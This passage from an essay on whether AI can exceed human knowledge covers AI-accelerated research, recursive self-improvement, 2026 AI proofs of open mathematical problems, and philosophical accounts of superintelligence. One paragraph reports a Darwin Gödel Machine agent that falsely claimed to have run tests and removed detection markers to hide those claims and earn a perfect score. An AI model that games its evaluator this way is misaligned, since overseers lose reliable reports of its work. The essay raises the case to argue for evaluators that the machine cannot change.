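METR appears to contradict Anthropic's August statement because the two used different baselines. METR compared the pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with the same period without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the pace would have been about 1.2 without the additional use of AI, which means AI multiplied it by roughly 1.6. This calculation is rough because researchers already used some AI in the earlier period, but it fits both of Anthropic's estimates.

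Readers cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

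METR also warned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

Earlier evidence points in the same direction, and most of it also comes from Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared model and human choices of the next step in a research session, according to a summary by gentic.news. The best model's choice was better than the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

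### Why a faster pace need not sustain itself

Research can speed up without continuing to accelerate. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that he left out the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, even with the help of earlier ones.

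They call progress self-sustaining if it speeds up even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. In their model this happens if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor compares the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, *g_A*, with that of research effort, *g_R*. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less computation to reach a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the factor is about 1. The last factor is how much more capable models become as efficiency grows. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, a model gains about 6.5 points when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The middle factor is how much each extra point adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well.

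Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each point would have to add roughly 15%. To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

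A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency gives models another 6.5 points, which raises research effort about 1.75-fold at 9% per point. In this model, effort has to rise 2.7-fold to keep the same pace, because improvements get harder to find. Without more people and chips to supply the rest, progress would slow down.

As Cunningham and colleagues say, the staff's estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came with the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence about the past but weak evidence about the present. It also predates METR's report, and some Anthropic employees said in informal polls in October that the newest model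 made them up to 12 times as fast.

The paper also makes Chollet's point about bottlenecks precise. Suppose training has two stages that each take 1 unit of computation, and AI can improve only the second. If it cuts that stage to a tenth of the computation, the total falls from 2 to 1.1, so training is 1.8 times as efficient. If it cuts the stage to a thousandth, the total is still slightly more than 1. Efficiency can at most double unless something also improves the first stage. The same kind of limit applies to AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training, because speeding up a calculation reduces only the time spent on that calculation. A shortage of data, or of chips for experiments, would limit progress in the same way.

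Progress might also accelerate only in narrow abilities, such as making code and algorithms more efficient, where a program can easily check the result. METR saw the same limitation in its own measurements. For the origin argument, this limitation matters more than the pace, because even very fast improvement in skills that models already have would still count as a quantitative gain.

Commentators disagree about how close AI is to full recursive self-improvement. The blogger thezvi sees "no clear bottlenecks in the way" and thinks a simple extrapolation puts it less than a year away. That may be right, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot tell how strongly the lack of visible bottlenecks supports this forecast.

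### What people still supply

At Anthropic, people have become one of the bottlenecks. Agents that work interactively with employees spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Decoder reports that reviewing code written by Claude has also become a bottleneck.

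The Decoder connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people needed as long as before for the other 10%, the project would go only ten times as fast. Diario Popular's account of METR's report is consistent with this, since Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants.

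The main tasks still left to people are choosing problems and judging when an approach is a dead end. The comparison of next steps suggests that models are catching up on the second, at least within a session that a person has started. People also still run the outer loop: they decide which models to train, how much computing power each experiment gets and which results go into the next model. All of this is human input, as a defender of the origin argument can point out, but it reflects how companies work in 2026, and nothing in it prevents a machine from taking over more of the loop.

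There is a reason to keep the evaluator and the goal, unlike other parts of the system, out of the machine's reach. Researchers working on the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to stop its agents from claiming to have run tests they had not run. They added markers to the agents' output so that a program could detect false claims, and scored the agents on how few it found. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which kept the program from detecting the false claims that remained.

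Any system that can rewrite how it is scored can take this shortcut, and the easiest way to raise its score may have nothing to do with improving its ability. A machine could write a new evaluator, and it might be better than any that people could write. To find out whether it was better, someone would have to test it against a standard that the machine could not change.

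## AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026

Nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem, so a machine that can only repeat what people have worked out should never solve one. If a machine does solve one, a defender of the origin argument has much less reason to suspect that the answer was in its training data than if people already knew the answer.

The problem does have to be open, though. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom had missed, and the researchers involved admitted their mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

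Less than a year later, OpenAI announced that a then unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten major open problems. One result was a new upper limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. People prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then translated each argument into Lean so that a computer could check it.

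Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes what it is like when an AI proof builds on one's own work. His problem concerns games whose players share quantum entanglement. If the players cannot always win a single game, their chance of winning *n* games at once should shrink as *n* grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at least as fast as an inverse power of *n*, and he always meant to come back and prove that it shrinks exponentially. For 100 games, an inverse power such as 1/*n* is 1%, while an exponential such as 0.9ⁿ is about 0.003%.

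OpenAI's proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped. It overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably knew "in some collective fashion". He presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, but he had not yet digested the proof himself. Yuen was one of the people most likely to know the answer, and he did not, although other people may have known most of what the proof required.

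### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths motion out) and *f* is any external force. The second equation states that the fluid cannot be compressed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A proof of any one of four statements would settle it:

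| Statement | External force | Space | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | unbounded | the flow always stays smooth |
| B | none | repeats like wallpaper | the flow always stays smooth |
| C | a smooth one | unbounded | some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | a smooth one | repeats like wallpaper | some smooth flow breaks down |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D by an internal model "significantly more capable" than Astra. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, though its energy stays finite.

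The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to choose a flow that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the equation and define the force as whatever is left over, but that force usually becomes infinite too, and then the flow doesn't count.

A simpler equation shows the problem. A speed *v* changes at the rate *v*² + *f*, where *f* is the force. If *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), its rate of change and *v*² both equal 1/(1 − *t*)². Both become infinite at *t* = 1, but they cancel, so *f* is always 0. If we add *t* to the speed, they no longer cancel, and the force becomes 1 − *t*² − 2*t*/(1 − *t*), which is also infinite at *t* = 1. OpenAI's model had to find a three-dimensional flow whose infinite terms cancel and leave a smooth force, even though viscosity tends to prevent the breakdown.

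*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that statements A and B remain open. The prize rules accept a proof of C, but we still do not know whether a fluid can break down without an external force.

### The run of 10,000 agents

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. On the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow stays smooth, while others tried to find a flow that breaks down.

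One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that these can develop a singularity without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. During the run, it switched them to a further trained version of the model and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

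The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, enough text for roughly a million books. The total for all the problems was 300 billion tokens, which the programmer Simon Willison priced at $15 million using Astra's public rates. At those rates, Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI has said only that the work cost millions. Noam Brown, a researcher there, called it a "very expensive process" but added that such costs tend to fall, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

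People chose the problems, assigned the statements and decided where to concentrate the effort after the Euler result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone and notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the human guidance contributed, because OpenAI's papers do not describe how the agents found the proofs.

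### The dispute over credit

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the proof. They call it "forcing" because it uses the external force to break the equations. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University began working on the approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used Anthropic's language models to work through the possibilities, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations break down, according to Scientific American. Their version used an external force, unlike OpenAI's later one. They published this and two related results with Lean proofs while OpenAI's proof was still unavailable, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*.

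Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour behind its effort turned out to be about the pair. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. However, the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, according to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026).

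Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work. The dispute has less bearing on the origin argument. Even if Buckmaster's account is right, he and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, so they had no Navier–Stokes proof for OpenAI to take. At most, they supplied a direction. The rumour alone may have helped, since it is easier to spend millions of dollars on a problem that someone is said to have solved.

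### What the Lean check guarantees

Lean accepted the proof, so mathematicians had good reason to trust the result before reading all 166 pages of the paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the proof as by far the most important by AI to date, if it held up under further scrutiny.

A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code and the paper do not match. Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal theorem, but it does not compare that proof with the one people read.

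An AI can correct a faulty proof while translating it into Lean, so Lean's acceptance of the translation does not show that the original proof was sound. In one school algebra example, Astra was asked to translate a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factors the expression incorrectly as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

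Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code. The paper controls the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the code needs *m* + 5, which makes its result weaker. The paper and the code also give different estimates of an effect of pressure and prove them in different ways. When the researchers asked Astra about each passage, it confirmed the mismatch in just over three minutes.

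The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than its published explanation. The theorem is enough for step 3, since nobody had a proof of either kind before.

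Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no method works in every case. People can still check whether a particular Lean theorem states the problem the Clay Institute posed.

### Local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October and announced another three results on 26 October. The only mathematical one of the three settles the Kakeya conjecture if it is correct. The conjecture states that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space it lies in, even though such a set can be extremely thin. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

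OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at one instant, but Sogge conjectured that they are much less concentrated on average over a period of time. In 2019, Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case. A proof for every dimension implies the Kakeya conjecture for every dimension.

According to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the model produced its proof on 18 October by introducing a new auxiliary differential equation. So far, this description comes from OpenAI, which built the model. OpenAI released the result publicly but did not appoint reviewers. If specialists agree that the auxiliary equation is new, the model did something like inventing a term, which Samuel's checkers program could not do.

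### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second October result goes against what most experts believed. In the problem known as 3-SAT, we have *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each join at most three variables with "or". The question is whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that for some constant δ above zero, every algorithm needs at least about

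$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps in the worst case. Better algorithms may lower the exponent, but it will always grow in proportion to *n*. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast solution either.

To refute the exponential time hypothesis, an algorithm needs an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, as √*n* does. For a million variables, 2 to the power *n*/100 is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, while 2 to the power √*n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both running times are too long to be practical, so a refutation need not help solve real problems. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions, which is thought to be harder than finding out whether one exists. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, but it is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

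Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a separate disproof with its own Lean files. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, the same date OpenAI gives for its own model's discovery. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) also quotes Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology, who expected OpenAI's proof to survive scrutiny but warned that people still had to check whether the Lean theorem matched the paper's claim.

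Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an outside review. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and no independent group had validated the proof by the end of October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

If the disproof holds, it counts more heavily against the origin argument than Navier–Stokes does. Most of the models' training text about the hypothesis treated it as true, so copying or averaging that text would not have led them to an algorithm that refutes it. Williams had long been sceptical of the hypothesis, but he had no such algorithm.

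### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. The Millennium problem is to construct the theory rigorously, without approximations, and then show that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first part. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross instead of publishing it.

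On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied, having checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint reported that its members did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated.

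Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that the result solves even the first part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage in the official statement that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument can show that ever finer approximations to a theory have a limit while revealing little about it. Similarly, any endless sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a part that settles towards some limit, but we can't tell from this fact alone what the limit is or whether it is the only one. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has two, because its zeros settle at 0 and its ones at 1.

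If Woit has described the result correctly, the wording supports him. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the statement with Witten, sat on the committee, so it is unlikely that everyone missed the exclusion. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". The disagreement is mostly about how much of the prize problem the theorem covers, since Woit does not claim that the theorem is false.

In late November the committee released the written proof after complaints about its secrecy. The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) and what OpenAI had called a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of this additional material highly incomplete. He objects that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires,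 and he sees few new ideas in any of the work.

### New knowledge or brute force

On one reading, these results show that machines have now gone beyond what people knew. Córdoba, Balaban and Yuen supplied starting points but not the proofs, and most experts expected the opposite answer on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If so, step 3 of the origin argument fails in its only plausible sense, which is that a machine cannot know more than people have already worked out.

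The evidence for this view is selective. OpenAI chose which results to announce, and without a list of its failures nobody can calculate a success rate. The mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI set up has recommended that companies publish how they select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The Navier–Stokes run began with all the open Millennium problems, but by the end most of the agents' work was going into one. Success in mathematics, where Lean can check every attempt, may also not carry over to fields where attempts are harder to check.

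On the other reading, the machines recombined human techniques by brute force and produced proofs that even experts cannot follow. Witten's remark about ten Balabans fits this reading well because it implies that the problem needed more labour, not a better kind of mind. Yuen's impression that other people already knew the techniques also fits. At a Royal Society meeting in October, mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

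The agents must have been good at telling which ideas were promising, because brute force could not have covered every possible proof. A proof with only 20 steps and 1,000 options at each step would have 10⁶⁰ candidates, and 130 billion tokens would cover a negligible fraction of them. Scale also does not explain the results of smaller efforts. OpenAI's earlier ten solutions cost an average of $200 each, although that figure may leave out attempts on problems the model failed to solve. Nearly 100 agents working for 50 hours on the Euler equations used about 5,000 agent-hours, whereas 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would use 880,000.

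Human mathematicians also combine techniques that others invented, so calling the AI proofs recombination is not a strong objection. Even if they are recombination, they established theorems that nobody had proved before. Whether any of the proofs required a new concept or method is a separate question about the quality of the gain.

The difficulty of following the proofs is a loss for mathematics, but it is weak support for the origin argument, because experts who cannot follow a proof are unlikely to have been its source. The difficulty may also be temporary, since a proof can be hard to read simply because it is badly written. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by early November mathematicians were racing to simplify the AI proofs. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* mentions that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups began using AI agents to produce explanatory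 documents from it.

The mass gap would be a harder test of the recombination view. Witten believes that it has no starting point comparable to Balaban's work, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a machine proved the mass gap soon, critics would find it much harder to credit the result to an unfinished human programme.

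## More knowledge versus a better kind of thinking

A defender of the origin argument can accept all the proofs of 2026 and still hold to step 4, according to which AI can grow without limit in quantity but not in quality. On this view, OpenAI's agents had more knowledge, more time and more copies of themselves than any mathematician, and used them to apply methods that people had invented. The strength of this defence depends on how much a machine can achieve through greater quantity alone, and on what would count as a better kind of thinking.

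### What a million-fold speed-up buys

For one simple method, full-width search, we can calculate the answer. A program that uses it examines every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on down to a fixed depth. If a typical position offers *b* moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*ᵈ positions. A computer that is a million times faster can look *x* moves further in the same time, where

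$$b^{\,d+x} = 10^6\, b^{\,d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log b}$$

In chess, where *b* is about 35, the gain is 3.9 moves, or roughly two for each side. In Go, where *b* is about 250, it is 2.5 moves. Real chess programs skip lines that cannot affect the result, which at best doubles these figures. A game of chess often lasts 80 such moves, and searching every line to the end would cover about 10¹²³ positions, which no conceivable gain in speed would make possible.

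A better way of judging positions can achieve much more. A full-width search four moves deep covers about 1.5 million positions. If a program can narrow each position to the only three moves that deserve attention, it can search nearly 13 moves deep with the same effort. With perfect judgement, it would not need to look past its next move. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, and AlphaGo Zero's network played strong Go without looking ahead.

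So the distinction behind step 4 is real. More of the old method would not have produced what better judgement did, at least not in any time available. The time limit matters because full-width search plays perfect chess if given unlimited time, and every improvement in chess is then only an improvement in speed. The difference between quantity and quality therefore exists only for thinkers with limited time.

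Chess also seems to refute step 4 directly, since some of AlphaZero's concepts were apparently new even to grandmasters. Anyone who defends the step by replying that such concepts aren't a better *kind* of thinking needs to explain what would be.

### Where Bostrom, Boden and Deutsch draw the line

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three ways of being far more intelligent than people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He calculates that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

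Bostrom illustrates quality with other animals, whose lack of language is not due to slow thinking or small numbers. The writer Vernor Vinge had asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running at enormous speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. These examples make the idea easier to grasp, but they give us no way to tell whether a particular machine has a better kind of thinking than ours.

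In Bostrom's terms, step 4 permits the first two kinds of superintelligence and rules out the third. But he argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two. A machine that did a thousand years of work a day could spend that time designing better minds. Anyone who defends step 4 while granting a machine unlimited speed therefore has to explain why that work would never succeed.

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, classified creative ideas instead of minds. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) she describes three kinds of creativity:

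- **Combinational:** joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- **Exploratory:** finding out what an accepted style or set of rules allows.
- **Transformational:** changing the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

Non-Euclidean geometry is an example of the third kind. Mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries that his system excludes. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that no one has had before.

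The clearest version of step 4 is that machines can combine and explore but never transform, which is close to how sceptics read the AI proofs. Even if this is true, a machine that was good enough at combination and exploration would outdo nearly every scientist, because those two make up most of science.

Exploration and transformation are also hard to separate. A program that changes its own rules is exploring a larger space, the space of possible rules, and the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formally described transformation this way in 2006. If that makes the program's ideas mere exploration, then the mathematicians who dropped Euclid's assumption were merely exploring too. Boden thought that programs could transform their rules, but that getting them to recognise which results were valuable was harder. That is a problem with the evaluator rather than with where the program came from.

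The physicist David Deutsch denies that a machine could have a better kind of thinking than people have. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He relies partly on the universality of computers, which means that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, a machine can exceed people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using machines.

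If Deutsch is right, the origin argument's conclusion is true, but not because AI's knowledge and rules come from humans. The same limit would apply to visitors from another planet. It would also give the argument's defenders little comfort, because a machine that became a universal explainer would be our equal in kind, and no person could surpass it in that respect either.

Deutsch's argument ignores time, as Kolmogorov's measure does. A woman carrying out a program's instructions by hand, at one a second, would need 32 years to finish a billion of them, which an ordinary processor does in about a second. She might also finish without understanding what the program had done, so the ability to carry out any computation does not by itself give someone the ability to understand any concept. Deutsch could be right in principle even if machines routinely used concepts that nobody would live long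 enough to learn. For practical purposes, I would count those concepts as a difference in quality.

### Quantity in place of quality

Yang's Stanford statistics dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), ends with a chapter on whether AI can be smarter than its creators. The dissertation lists three ways in which people still limit language models: the models learn poorly from small, specialised collections of text, they depend on a finite supply of human writing, and their training uses only the methods that researchers have found.

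The experiment on the second limit, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, asks how much a model can gain from a fixed collection of text without help from a stronger model:

1. A search program finds pairs of closely related documents in the collection.
2. A language model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. That model then writes a large number of new documents.
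4. A model trains on the real and the new documents together.

Yang compares the result with two other models that used the same amount of computation, one trained repeatedly on the original documents and the other on 20 times as much distinct real text. The self-written documents recovered about 43% of the second model's advantage over the first in answering questions when the models had 3 billion parameters, and about 58% when they had 6 billion. For example, if repeating the original documents gave a score of 50 and the extra real text gave 54, a 43% recovery would mean a score of 51.7.

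The data processing inequality implies that the new documents cannot contain facts about the world that the originals lacked. Yang's explanation is that related documents share an underlying concept, so a model that learns to write one from the other has to work out the concept and can then write about it in new ways. The generated documents stayed on topic without simply copying, although some contained factual errors. This fits the earlier finding that computation can reveal structure that a limited reader would miss.

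For the third limit, language models proposed changes to a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and a computer tested each change. The unchanged method reached 48.0% accuracy. One idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, shifting the mix of easy and hard problems as the model improved, raised accuracy to 64.0%. Another, giving extra weight to the words the model had attended to most, lowered it to 45.2%. This approach works because a computer can try many ideas and discard most of them.

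Yang claims no more than this for his own results. He writes that "AI compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity", since human text is better but machines can produce as much text as needed. A defender of step 4 could accept that description unchanged. But another experiment in the dissertation complicates it, because a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of reasoning did about as well as one trained on the full collection of 59,000, though the margin of error was wide. In that case quality replaced quantity, but people had designed the method for selecting the examples.

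To suggest that something deeper is possible, Yang turns to Albert Einstein. In 1917 Einstein applied his theory of gravity, general relativity, to the universe as a whole. In the simplest case, where space is flat, the theory gives

$$\left(\frac{\dot a}{a}\right)^2 = \frac{8\pi G}{3}\,\rho$$

Here *a* is the scale of the universe, *ȧ* is the rate at which that scale changes, *G* is the gravitational constant and *ρ* is the density of matter. If there is any matter, the right-hand side is positive, so *ȧ* cannot be zero and the universe must be expanding or contracting. Einstein considered a curved universe instead, which can stand still for an instant but then starts to collapse. Like most astronomers of the time, he believed the universe was static, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to hold it still. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies recede from us at speeds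 that increase with their distance. Yang concludes that Einstein's equations implied more than he knew.

The example of Einstein's equations is less helpful than it looks. In 1922 another person, Alexander Friedmann, had to work out what they implied, and they did not settle whether the universe was expanding or contracting. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, but the original equations, applied to ordinary matter, require it to slow down. Cosmologists therefore put Einstein's cosmological constant back, with a different value.

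Yang calls his analogy "suggestive, not rigorous". It illustrates what is wrong with step 3, because a theory can have true consequences that its author rejects. But it has little bearing on step 4, because everyone agrees that machines can derive the consequences of given equations. A defender of the argument doubts that a machine could find the equations in the first place, as Einstein did.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

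Chollet proposed another way of drawing the line in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a designer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Intelligence, in his sense, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of what the system had to work out}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

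Someone who plays ten games of chess a day for 30 years plays about 110,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million, 400 times as many, to reach a higher level. It has far more skill than any person, but a person learns much more from each game. If a new program needed twice the practice to learn twice as much, Chollet's ratio would stay about the same.

Step 4 can now be stated precisely as the claim that machines will gain skill by consuming more data but will never learn as efficiently as people. This does not follow from the human origin of their knowledge and rules. People write the learning rule, but they do not have to limit it to their own level of efficiency.

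Chollet's measure is also only one of several. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six definitions, including scores on IQ tests, success at complex problems and adaptation to an environment. Chen prefers one based on predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen holds that such definitions are more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. A defender can therefore choose Chollet's, but should do so before seeing which side does better.

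### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on his definition. In the older tests, the system sees a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the tasks assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object or simple counting, which children usually acquire before age four.

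A suitable method can replace much of the computing power needed for these puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of one public set, partly because its designers made it preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Training and testing took little more than four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 17% of the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. Like better judgement in chess, this was an improvement in quality, but it came from people.

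ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, 2026). A player has to learn how each game works and what counts as winning by trying things, then use that knowledge in harder levels. First-time human players solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

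The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

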